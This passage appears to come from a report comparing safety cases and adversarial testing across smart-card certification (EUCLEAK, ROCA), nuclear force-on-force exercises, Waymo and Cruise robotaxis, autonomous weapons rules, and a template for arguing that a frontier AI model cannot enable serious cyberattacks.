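In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK* (2024), which describes a flaw in chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of secure chips. The time one calculation took depended slightly on a secret number, so someone who had a device containing the chip for a few minutes could take measurements and later recover its key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in.

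Roche estimates that the flaw was more than 14 years old. Between 2010 and 2024, the affected chips and software went through about 80 evaluations, all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

The natural defence of the certificates is that Roche, a specialist in breaking secure chips who spent two years on the project, was a stronger attacker than the evaluators had to consider. If so, his success doesn't show that the certificates were wrong, because they covered only weaker attackers.

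But under the scoring tables, the attack seems to fall short of the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Working it out took an expert more than a month (5 points each for time and expertise) with, at most, specialised equipment (3). Roche puts the basic cost of his setup at about €10,000. If a proficient technician (2) could repeat the attack within a day (3) with similar equipment (4), the total is 22, the same as for the original travel card. Even if we assume that repeating it takes an expert several days, and add points for the length of the project and for the similar card that Roche practised on, the total is 28.

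This estimate is rough, and a certifier who thought the attack needed experts in several fields could get to 32. But according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products that BSI had certified apparently needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software. The evaluators therefore seem to have missed an attack that the certificates were supposed to cover.

It is harder to say why the laboratories missed it. Measuring a chip's timing or power use is a well-known type of attack, and ENISA now lists it among those that evaluators must at least consider. The laboratories also probably had better access than Roche, who had to work out Infineon's design from the outside, using a different company's card that had a similar chip and let him choose the keys.

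Roche believes nobody had previously shown that this calculation could leak secrets in this way, so evaluators had no published attack to copy. He also had far more time than they did. He first looked for a weakness in another part of the software and found nothing. A laboratory with three months to test an entire chip might well have stopped there.

The 80 evaluations are weaker evidence than they sound because they weren't independent searches. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it is 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. So either each evaluation had a much smaller chance of finding it, or the evaluators shared a blind spot, or both. Many of the 80 were repeat evaluations of chips that had already passed, and one pair of chip versions received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. The three checks on the Nimrod safety case had much the same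 weakness.

The repair went better than the evaluations. Roche reported the flaw to Infineon, the affected companies and the German and French certifiers in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by July. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's software with its own.

The practical danger was also limited, because an attacker had to get hold of the device and open its case. Roche advised people to keep using their keys, since logging in without one was riskier. Swissbit, which sells a similar device, rated the flaw's severity 4.9 out of 10 in its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024).

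One missed flaw is weak evidence of how many flaws Common Criteria evaluations caught. Outsiders rarely hear about products that failed evaluation and went back for repair. As with safety cases, there is little direct evidence on how well the system works overall.

### ROCA: a flaw that needed no access to the card

Infineon's chips had already failed in a more damaging way. In October 2017, researchers including Petr Svenda, of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, revealed a flaw in how the chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. Each RSA user has a private key and a matching public key, which anyone may see. Calculating the private key from the public one should be practically impossible, but the affected chips chose their keys from too narrow a range, which made the calculation feasible.

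Svenda (2025), in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis*, reports that breaking an affected key of a common length takes about 140 years of processor time, compared with more than six million billion years for a properly random key. An attacker who rented 1,000 processors could do it in about seven weeks, without touching the card or owning any laboratory equipment. Svenda estimates that between one and two billion chips were affected.

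The flaw had been present in certified devices since at least 2012, according to *ROCA*, the CRoCS researchers' own page. Some of these devices were certified at EAL5+, an overall Common Criteria grade for how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product. SC Magazine UK's *ROCA the role of key generation and decrypting of private keys* (2017) found this hard to excuse, because the flaw was in a mature function that evaluators should have examined closely. It also complained that vendors routinely press laboratories to work faster.

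The security company RSA was more forgiving. In *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), it called the flaw subtle and said this wasn't the usual story of a company inventing its own cryptography. That may partly excuse Infineon's designers, but it does little to defend the certificates, because buyers expect an expensive evaluation to find subtle flaws.

The estimates of the attacker's effort also changed. CERT-EU had to update *RSA Key Generation Prone to Factorization Attack* (2017), its warning to EU institutions, within three weeks because people had reported more efficient attacks.

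Much of the disruption fell on people who had no part in the evaluation. Estonia, which used the chips in its national identity cards, blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November 2017 and began replacing their certificates (the digital credentials stored on them) nationwide (anarc.at, *ROCA*, 2017). Officials said they had seen no evidence of identity theft.

### Nuclear security: the state chooses the attacker

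American nuclear plants also defend against an attacker of a stated strength, but in their case the government decides how strong that attacker is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a "design basis threat", which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress told the NRC what to consider when revising this threat. Since 2007, plants have had to assume that attackers may attack in several teams and from several directions.

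The details are secret (background paper for the Wyoming Legislature, 2025). This is reasonable, because attackers who knew the limit would know how many people and weapons to bring. But people living near a plant therefore can't judge whether the government has assumed a strong enough attacker.

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. In these "force-on-force" exercises, a trained team plays the attackers and the plant's own guards try to stop them. Members of the US special operations forces help plan the scenarios, advise the attackers and judge their performance, as NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains. Judging the attackers is useful because inspectors need to know whether the guards won only because the attackers were poor.

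In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at power plants and one fuel facility. It rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The two ineffective ratings are worrying, given what the guards protect, but they also show that the test was hard enough for a plant to fail.

A success is weaker evidence about any single plant. The 33 exercises took place over 18 inspections, about two per inspection. If a plant's guards would lose to one attack in five, they would still win two independent exercises 64% of the time. But the exercises test more of the system than a chip laboratory does, because the attackers face guards, fences and alarms working together.

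In February 2026, the NRC's executive director for operations asked the commissioners to approve revisions to the exercises (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). King cited feedback from stakeholders and a 2025 executive order on reforming the agency. The NRC had been instructed to "reduce unnecessary burdens" in its wider inspection programme.

Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* reports that the commissioners then voted to phase out the agency-led exercises. Critics objected at once. Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) links the decision to the Trump administration's growing interference in the agency's safety work.

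Reducing the burden on operators is a reasonable aim, but the results are valuable in large part because the mock attackers are independent. If operators run the attacks themselves, they will have an obvious reason to prefer attackers who lose. The evidence that plants can meet the design basis threat could then become much weaker, even if the written definition of that threat doesn't change.

### Who bears the risk from a stronger attacker

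A chip developer chooses which attacker its product must resist when it writes the security target, though buyers and governments can insist on a minimum. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025), for example, defines secure elements, the chips that protect keys and identities, as chips designed for at least AVA_VAN.4. The people who carry the cards have almost no say in this choice and little in how attacks are scored. ENISA credits its list of attacks to experts from chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certifiers. These experts know the subject best, but most work for organisations that make money from certified products.

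Somebody has to bear the risk from attackers above the chosen level. American rules don't require a nuclear operator to defend against an enemy state. That is the government's job, so it is clear who is responsible for the defence, although the plant's neighbours would suffer if it failed. With smart cards, the risk passes to whoever relies on the chip, usually without their being asked. A bank can insure itself and cancel stolen cards, but a citizen whose government issues only one kind of identity card can't choose a better one.

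EUCLEAK and ROCA complicate this division, because people relying on the chips were also exposed to attackers the evaluation should have ruled out. A buyer who reads "high" on a certificate therefore needs to allow for flaws the evaluators missed as well as for stronger attackers. The scoring tables address only the stronger attackers. But because the tables are public, outsiders can check a newly discovered attack against the level on the certificate, as with EUCLEAK, which they couldn't do with a secret design basis threat.

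## Driverless cars: safety cases backed by miles driven

Unlike most high-risk products, driverless taxis can be compared with human drivers, because people drive on the same streets and the police record many of their crashes. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its own safety data page. That is enough to show that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But a regulator has to decide whether to approve a company's cars before the company has driven most of its miles, and the cars keep changing after approval.

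### How California issues permits

No federal agency approves a driverless car before it goes on the road in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged developers to submit safety self-assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them, according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. In June 2025, the agency stopped requiring reports of many trivial bumps.

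A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicle may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the taxi service. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules require a company to test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase (500,000 for heavy vehicles), before it applies to offer a commercial service.

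The company must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas that the DMV specifies. The DMV assesses the case and may bring in outside experts. Before granting a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules don't define.

The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that human drivers in Waymo's cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). A car that crashed twice as often would still have about a 44% chance of completing 100,000 miles without a crash, so approval has to rest mainly on the safety case.

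California's rules are still changing. They now allow heavy driverless trucks for the first time, and Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved for testing (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters union is suing the DMV to challenge the rules. California will also fine robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

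### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles, first published in 2020. The developer must set out its claims, arguments and evidence, and have them independently assessed. The standard sets no minimum mileage and doesn't prescribe particular technology. Much of it lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider, including ones that arise because there is no driver to look after the passengers or notice that something has broken.

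The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose a company claims that its car detects pedestrians at night from at least 50 metres away in all but one case in 10,000. If cars in service fail to do so once in every 1,000 cases, the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The Nimrod team could have used an indicator like this, since the aircraft's fuel couplings leaked far more often than its safety case claimed.

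California's rules don't simply adopt UL 4600. According to Covington, the DMV rejected commenters' objection that it was asking for more than the standard's definition of a safety case covers.

### Why 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety by mileage alone. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by the rate gives the testing needed for 95% confidence, as with the 3,000 clean trials of a chatbot. The fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

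A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles without a death needed to show that its death rate is no worse than the human rate. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other kinds of evidence before release.

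Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle the question. The 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, so it doesn't yet publish one separately.

The required distance also depends heavily on the benchmark. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is about twice RAND's rate, partly because it counts vehicles instead of deaths and leaves out freeways. With this benchmark, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 33% chance of the same result.

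Crashes that injure people are much more common than fatal ones, so developers can learn from them more quickly. But they then have to argue that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths. Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, give some support for this. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these are the company's own simulations, they are weaker evidence than its road record.

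### What a software change does to the evidence

The calculation also assumes that the same system drives all the miles. Suppose a company drives 5 million miles a week and releases new software every 13 weeks, so each version covers 65 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the company can rule out only death rates above about 4.6 per 100 million miles, more than four times RAND's benchmark. It could spend about a year collecting 275 million miles on one version, but it would have to leave known faults unrepaired in the meantime.

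Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions. It replies to critics that splitting the data would make the statistics less powerful, that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that researchers have long pooled data even from different manufacturers' systems when studying features such as automatic braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how Waymo's service has affected safety so far, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to release the next version, because a new fault may not resemble old ones. The past record mainly supports the claim that Waymo's process for testing new versions works.

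*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) discusses work by Bishop and colleagues, who consider it inevitable that developers will start with limited confidence and build it up during deployment. They offer a method for limiting the risk in the meantime. California's staged permits follow a similar idea. A company that makes any of seven specified changes, such as operating on different days, has to get its permit modified and supply more evidence.

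### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

The main claim of Waymo's safety case is that its driverless service is free of unreasonable risk. The company breaks this claim down by type of hazard, sets acceptance criteria in advance and tests each new version against those criteria. The tests cover the vehicle itself, how it drives and how the company operates it. Waymo says it uses this process to decide whether a version is safe enough, and uses crash data afterwards to check whether the process worked. This seems the right order, although Waymo sets its own criteria and judges whether it has met them.

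Outsiders have checked parts of Waymo's safety case. Waymo cites an independent audit of its remote assistance programme, in which staff advise cars in ambiguous situations. The audit found the programme in line with industry best practice. Waymo also publishes its mileage and identifies each of its crashes in the federal data, so anyone can recalculate its crash results.

The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways:

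| Type of crash, to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are derived from Waymo's rounded figures. The intervals are a simple calculation from those counts, not Waymo's own, and account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. They don't account for errors in the human benchmark, which most of the dispute is about.

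Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check for 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police, leaving 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo's cars very rarely rear-ended another vehicle. Other drivers rear-ended them about 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

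### Is the human benchmark fair?

Critics can point to large differences between benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, about 32% of the total, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. Both choices are defensible, since busy city streets have more crashes per mile, but with a fivefold difference between them, the exact percentage for San Francisco is not settled.

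The overall result depends less on the allowance for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes across all of Waymo's cities would still be about 74%.

Robotaxis also drive around empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers several companies, attributes to this about 42% of the apparent gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag-deployment crashes is much the same as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

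Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment "safe". Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. Newer cars are a tougher comparison, but that comparison does not exclude drunk drivers.

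The results also don't extend automatically to snow, freeways or other companies. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company, because only Waymo published enough mileage data.

### Cruise: losing a permit over what regulators weren't told

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

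Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

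Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, published in January 2024, found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, relying on the video to show it. The lawyers didn't find that anyone had intended to deceive the regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

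The finding about intent deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

One crash is weak evidence of a fleet's average risk, and a human driver had caused this one. The omission damaged Cruise's case for deployment more than the crash did, because a regulator gets most of its evidence from the company. If the company leaves out the worst part of a crash that people witnessed, the regulator has to question the test results that nobody else saw. The regulator can therefore rely on the rest of the safety case only if the company is candid, however safe its cars are.

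Company accounts can be incomplete even when no one intends to mislead. Operators write the crash narratives in the federal data. For 112 crashes, the report recorded an airbag deployment in a separate field, but Jang found that at least 20 of the narratives didn't mention it. Someone who read only the narrative would have thought these crashes were milder than they were.

### Attackers don't arrive at a steady rate

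Mileage is useful evidence because the ordinary causes of crashes are fairly stable. A company that drives another million miles in Phoenix will meet roughly as many red-light runners as it did in the last million. These ordinary causes include some hostile behaviour. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a simulated collision in which another driver cut in and braked at once, "consistent with antagonistic motive".

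A deliberate attack that has never happened before can start happening every night. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco showed online that placing a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet would immobilise it, and other people copied them. Nobody could have predicted from the cars' earlier miles how often this would happen, because that depended on how many people had seen the trick and wanted to use it.

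Each cone stopped only one car. A flaw in shared software could affect every car at once, and an attacker who exploited it might cause more crashes in an hour than the fleet had in its history. California's new rules also require companies to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an emergency message from local officials. If someone learned to forge those messages, the fleet's record of 271 million safe miles would not be evidence of what would happen next.

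An AI developer's record of millions of harmless conversations has the same limit. But AI developers can check their predictions against what happens in use, as Waymo does on the road, if they can detect the attacks that succeed.

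## Autonomous weapons: testing against an enemy who adapts

A weapon faces an enemy who is trying hard to defeat it and learns from each use, whereas a driverless car only occasionally meets someone who wants to stop it. Daniel Patt, of the Hudson Institute think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, was about 70% effective when Ukraine first used it, but that Russian jamming cut this to 6% within six weeks. Any tests the shell had passed no longer predicted how it would perform.

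The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive leaves testers to work out what the enemy will try, whereas nuclear regulators specify the attack that a plant must repel.

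The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive sets conditions for approving some kinds of weapon but bans none, although Lawfare notes a widespread belief, even inside the department, that it does ban some.

### From design to fielding

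Suppose a company proposes a drone that circles over a battlefield, looks for air-defence radars and attacks any it finds without asking an operator. Before formal development begins, the project needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These officials check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the drone will keep to the area and time its commander intended, and that its design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review.

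Testing starts with verification and validation. Engineers verify that the hardware and software meet their specification, and validate that a system that meets it does what its users need. They might verify that the drone recognises nearly every signal in its library of enemy radars, then discover during validation that it also attacks a civilian airport's radar.

Engineers use developmental tests to find and fix faults while they are still building the weapon. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A test would meet the directive's standard only if the opposing side were free to switch radars off, set up decoys, jam the drone and change tactics after seeing what worked. The directive also calls for repeated cyber tests, a search for unanticipated behaviour, and evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly.

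The directive's definition of "failure" supports this standard because it covers failures that the enemy causes through decoys, jamming or tampering with the supply chain, as well as software errors and operators' mistakes. A contractor therefore can't dismiss a bad result by pointing out that the opposing team fooled the sensors.

Before the weapon enters service, the officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. This time they check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. They also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or use that could make it fail.

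After any later change, engineers must test that the weapon's critical safety features still work. A modified version needs two new senior reviews if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Reopening the approval when the enemy changes is sensible, but read literally, this rule applies only to modified weapons. If the enemy adapts and the weapon stays the same, the approval seems to stand, although the service that owns the weapon must still watch for changes that call for more testing.

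### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews, though they still need testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as missiles, in attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, with an operator supervising
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects, with an operator supervising
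- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers

In 2023, the department added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense reported that the revision as a whole imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing, so the directive still requires testing the weapon against a realistic opponent. But the senior officials no longer have to confirm that this testing took place. The directive also sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require anyone to carry out the missed review later.

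Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waiver and called the directive as a whole an inadequate response to the risks. Some kind of waiver seems hard to avoid, because soldiers may die waiting for a defence against a new drone. But when the enemy keeps adapting, almost every new weapon can be called urgent, and the directive doesn't define "urgent".

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

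The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that Patriot's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and nobody had narrowed them to the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, probably wasn't working. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

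The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, with too little on the specific threat from Iraq or on false alarms.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles. But it found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that batteries received too little information from other units. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. Designers had built the system for heavy missile attacks, and instructors had taught operators to trust its software. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

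With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a small error rate is dangerous. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong more than 80% of the time. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

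The danger would have been hard to discover by counting shootdowns in a trial. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so a trial with 500 friendly flights would have had only about a 2.4% chance of producing one. (The rate per flight near a battery was higher, since many flights never went near one.) But testers could find the weaknesses without seeing a shootdown. The board said that many training exercises had already shown the identification system performing poorly, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. The Nimrod's leaking fuel couplings were a similar warning.

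No enemy trick caused either loss. A test that focuses on clever opponents could even make such accidents more likely if it rewards crews for firing quickly and includes too few friendly aircraft. "Realistic" testing therefore has to include everyone else in the area as well as the enemy.

Patriot was in service long before the first version of the directive in 2012. Under the present version, it would probably qualify for the exemption for systems that defend bases against fast attacks. That exemption relies on a supervising operator to stop a mistaken engagement. In the Tornado case, the operators had a minute to decide, with little outside information, and their training had encouraged them to believe the computer.

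### How much risk is acceptable?

The directive requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this doesn't mean getting the lowest possible risk by never firing. This is reasonable, since a Patriot battery that never fired would shoot down no friendly aircraft but would let every missile through. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and no equivalent of the gross-disproportion test in British safety law for working one out. It also doesn't specify how much confidence is "sufficient".

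Suppose the radar-hunting drone completes 300 independent test engagements without attacking anything it shouldn't. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that its rate of unintended attacks is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a force that used the drone 50 times would have about a 40% chance of at least one unintended attack. One reviewer might accept this risk to destroy an enemy's air defences, another might refuse it because the radars stand near a town, and both could say they had followed the directive.

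Figures for particular weapons may exist, because under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Outsiders can't check any such figures. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of any particular weapon. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to a Congressional Research Service report that Lawfare quotes. Lawfare saw no evidence that this had changed when it wrote.

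Some secrecy is necessary, since an enemy who saw a list of the decoys that fooled a weapon would know what to build. But the department could publish how many weapons it had reviewed, rejected or granted a waiver without revealing any weapon's weaknesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already publishes similar totals for its mock attacks on power plants.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provided a rare view of the department's AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials, each involved with a different weapon or tool. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, as a good team should. More worryingly, three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.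 Directive 3000.09 depends on monitoring to show when a weapon needs new tests, though not all ten projects were weapons and some were at an early stage.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone independent of a weapon's developers would judge its tests. Under the directive, this office oversees the standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, approves test plans for major programmes and directs what testing is required after a weapon changes.

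In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. His memo said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

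The military services run most operational tests themselves, so the cuts didn't stop testing. But the cuts left fewer independent people to tell a service that its test was too easy, and playing a convincing enemy takes a lot of skilled work. The office may shrink further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

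Other oversight staff are also scarce. The GAO found that the Pentagon division that helps teach staff to use AI responsibly had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The department had more than 300 AI projects under way.

### Rewriting the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI but also for rigorous testing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes so fast. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

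Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hurried rewrite of the directive could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the department had considered that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn an ally against hosting American forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). A test that measures only whether the weapon hits its targets would miss this kind of attack, in which the enemy tries to make the weapon fire at the wrong thing.

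The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the senior reviews and the adaptive-adversary standard into law. Its draft defence bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which might make it harder to ignore a recurring fault like Patriot's. But the bill relies on the shrunken test office to apply the standard. Liang reports that the House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

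Hegseth is trying to bring the military's drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command might test weapons more realistically because it would know how troops use them, but it would also be under pressure to deliver the weapons it was judging.

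The pressure for speed is already changing how the Pentagon approves defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes September 2026 instructions for commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and must use another service's test results when commanders face the same threat. A service can't repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This should prevent a lot of wasted work, provided officials recognise that a change in the enemy's drones can be a material change even when the defence is the same.

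## The cyber inability template: arguing that a model cannot do serious harm

A weapon has to keep working while an enemy studies it. An AI developer can seemingly avoid this problem with an inability argument. If a model can't help anyone carry out a serious attack, even with its safeguards removed, it doesn't matter how cleverly people prompt it. Developers mostly relied on this argument for 2024's frontier models, often without writing it down.

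In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a template for arguing that a model cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks. They chose cyberattacks because researchers already understood fairly well how this harm comes about. They offered the template as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims could be false for a real model.

### From the top claim to a test

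The main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk. In a full safety case, this claim would accompany others about chemical and biological weapons or loss of control. The developer would also have to argue that these claims cover every major risk and that the total risk is acceptable.

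The template divides the cyber claim by type of attack. Conventional attacks use techniques that defenders already know, so the developer can list them and test for them. Novel attacks can't be tested for because they don't exist yet, so the developer relies instead on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

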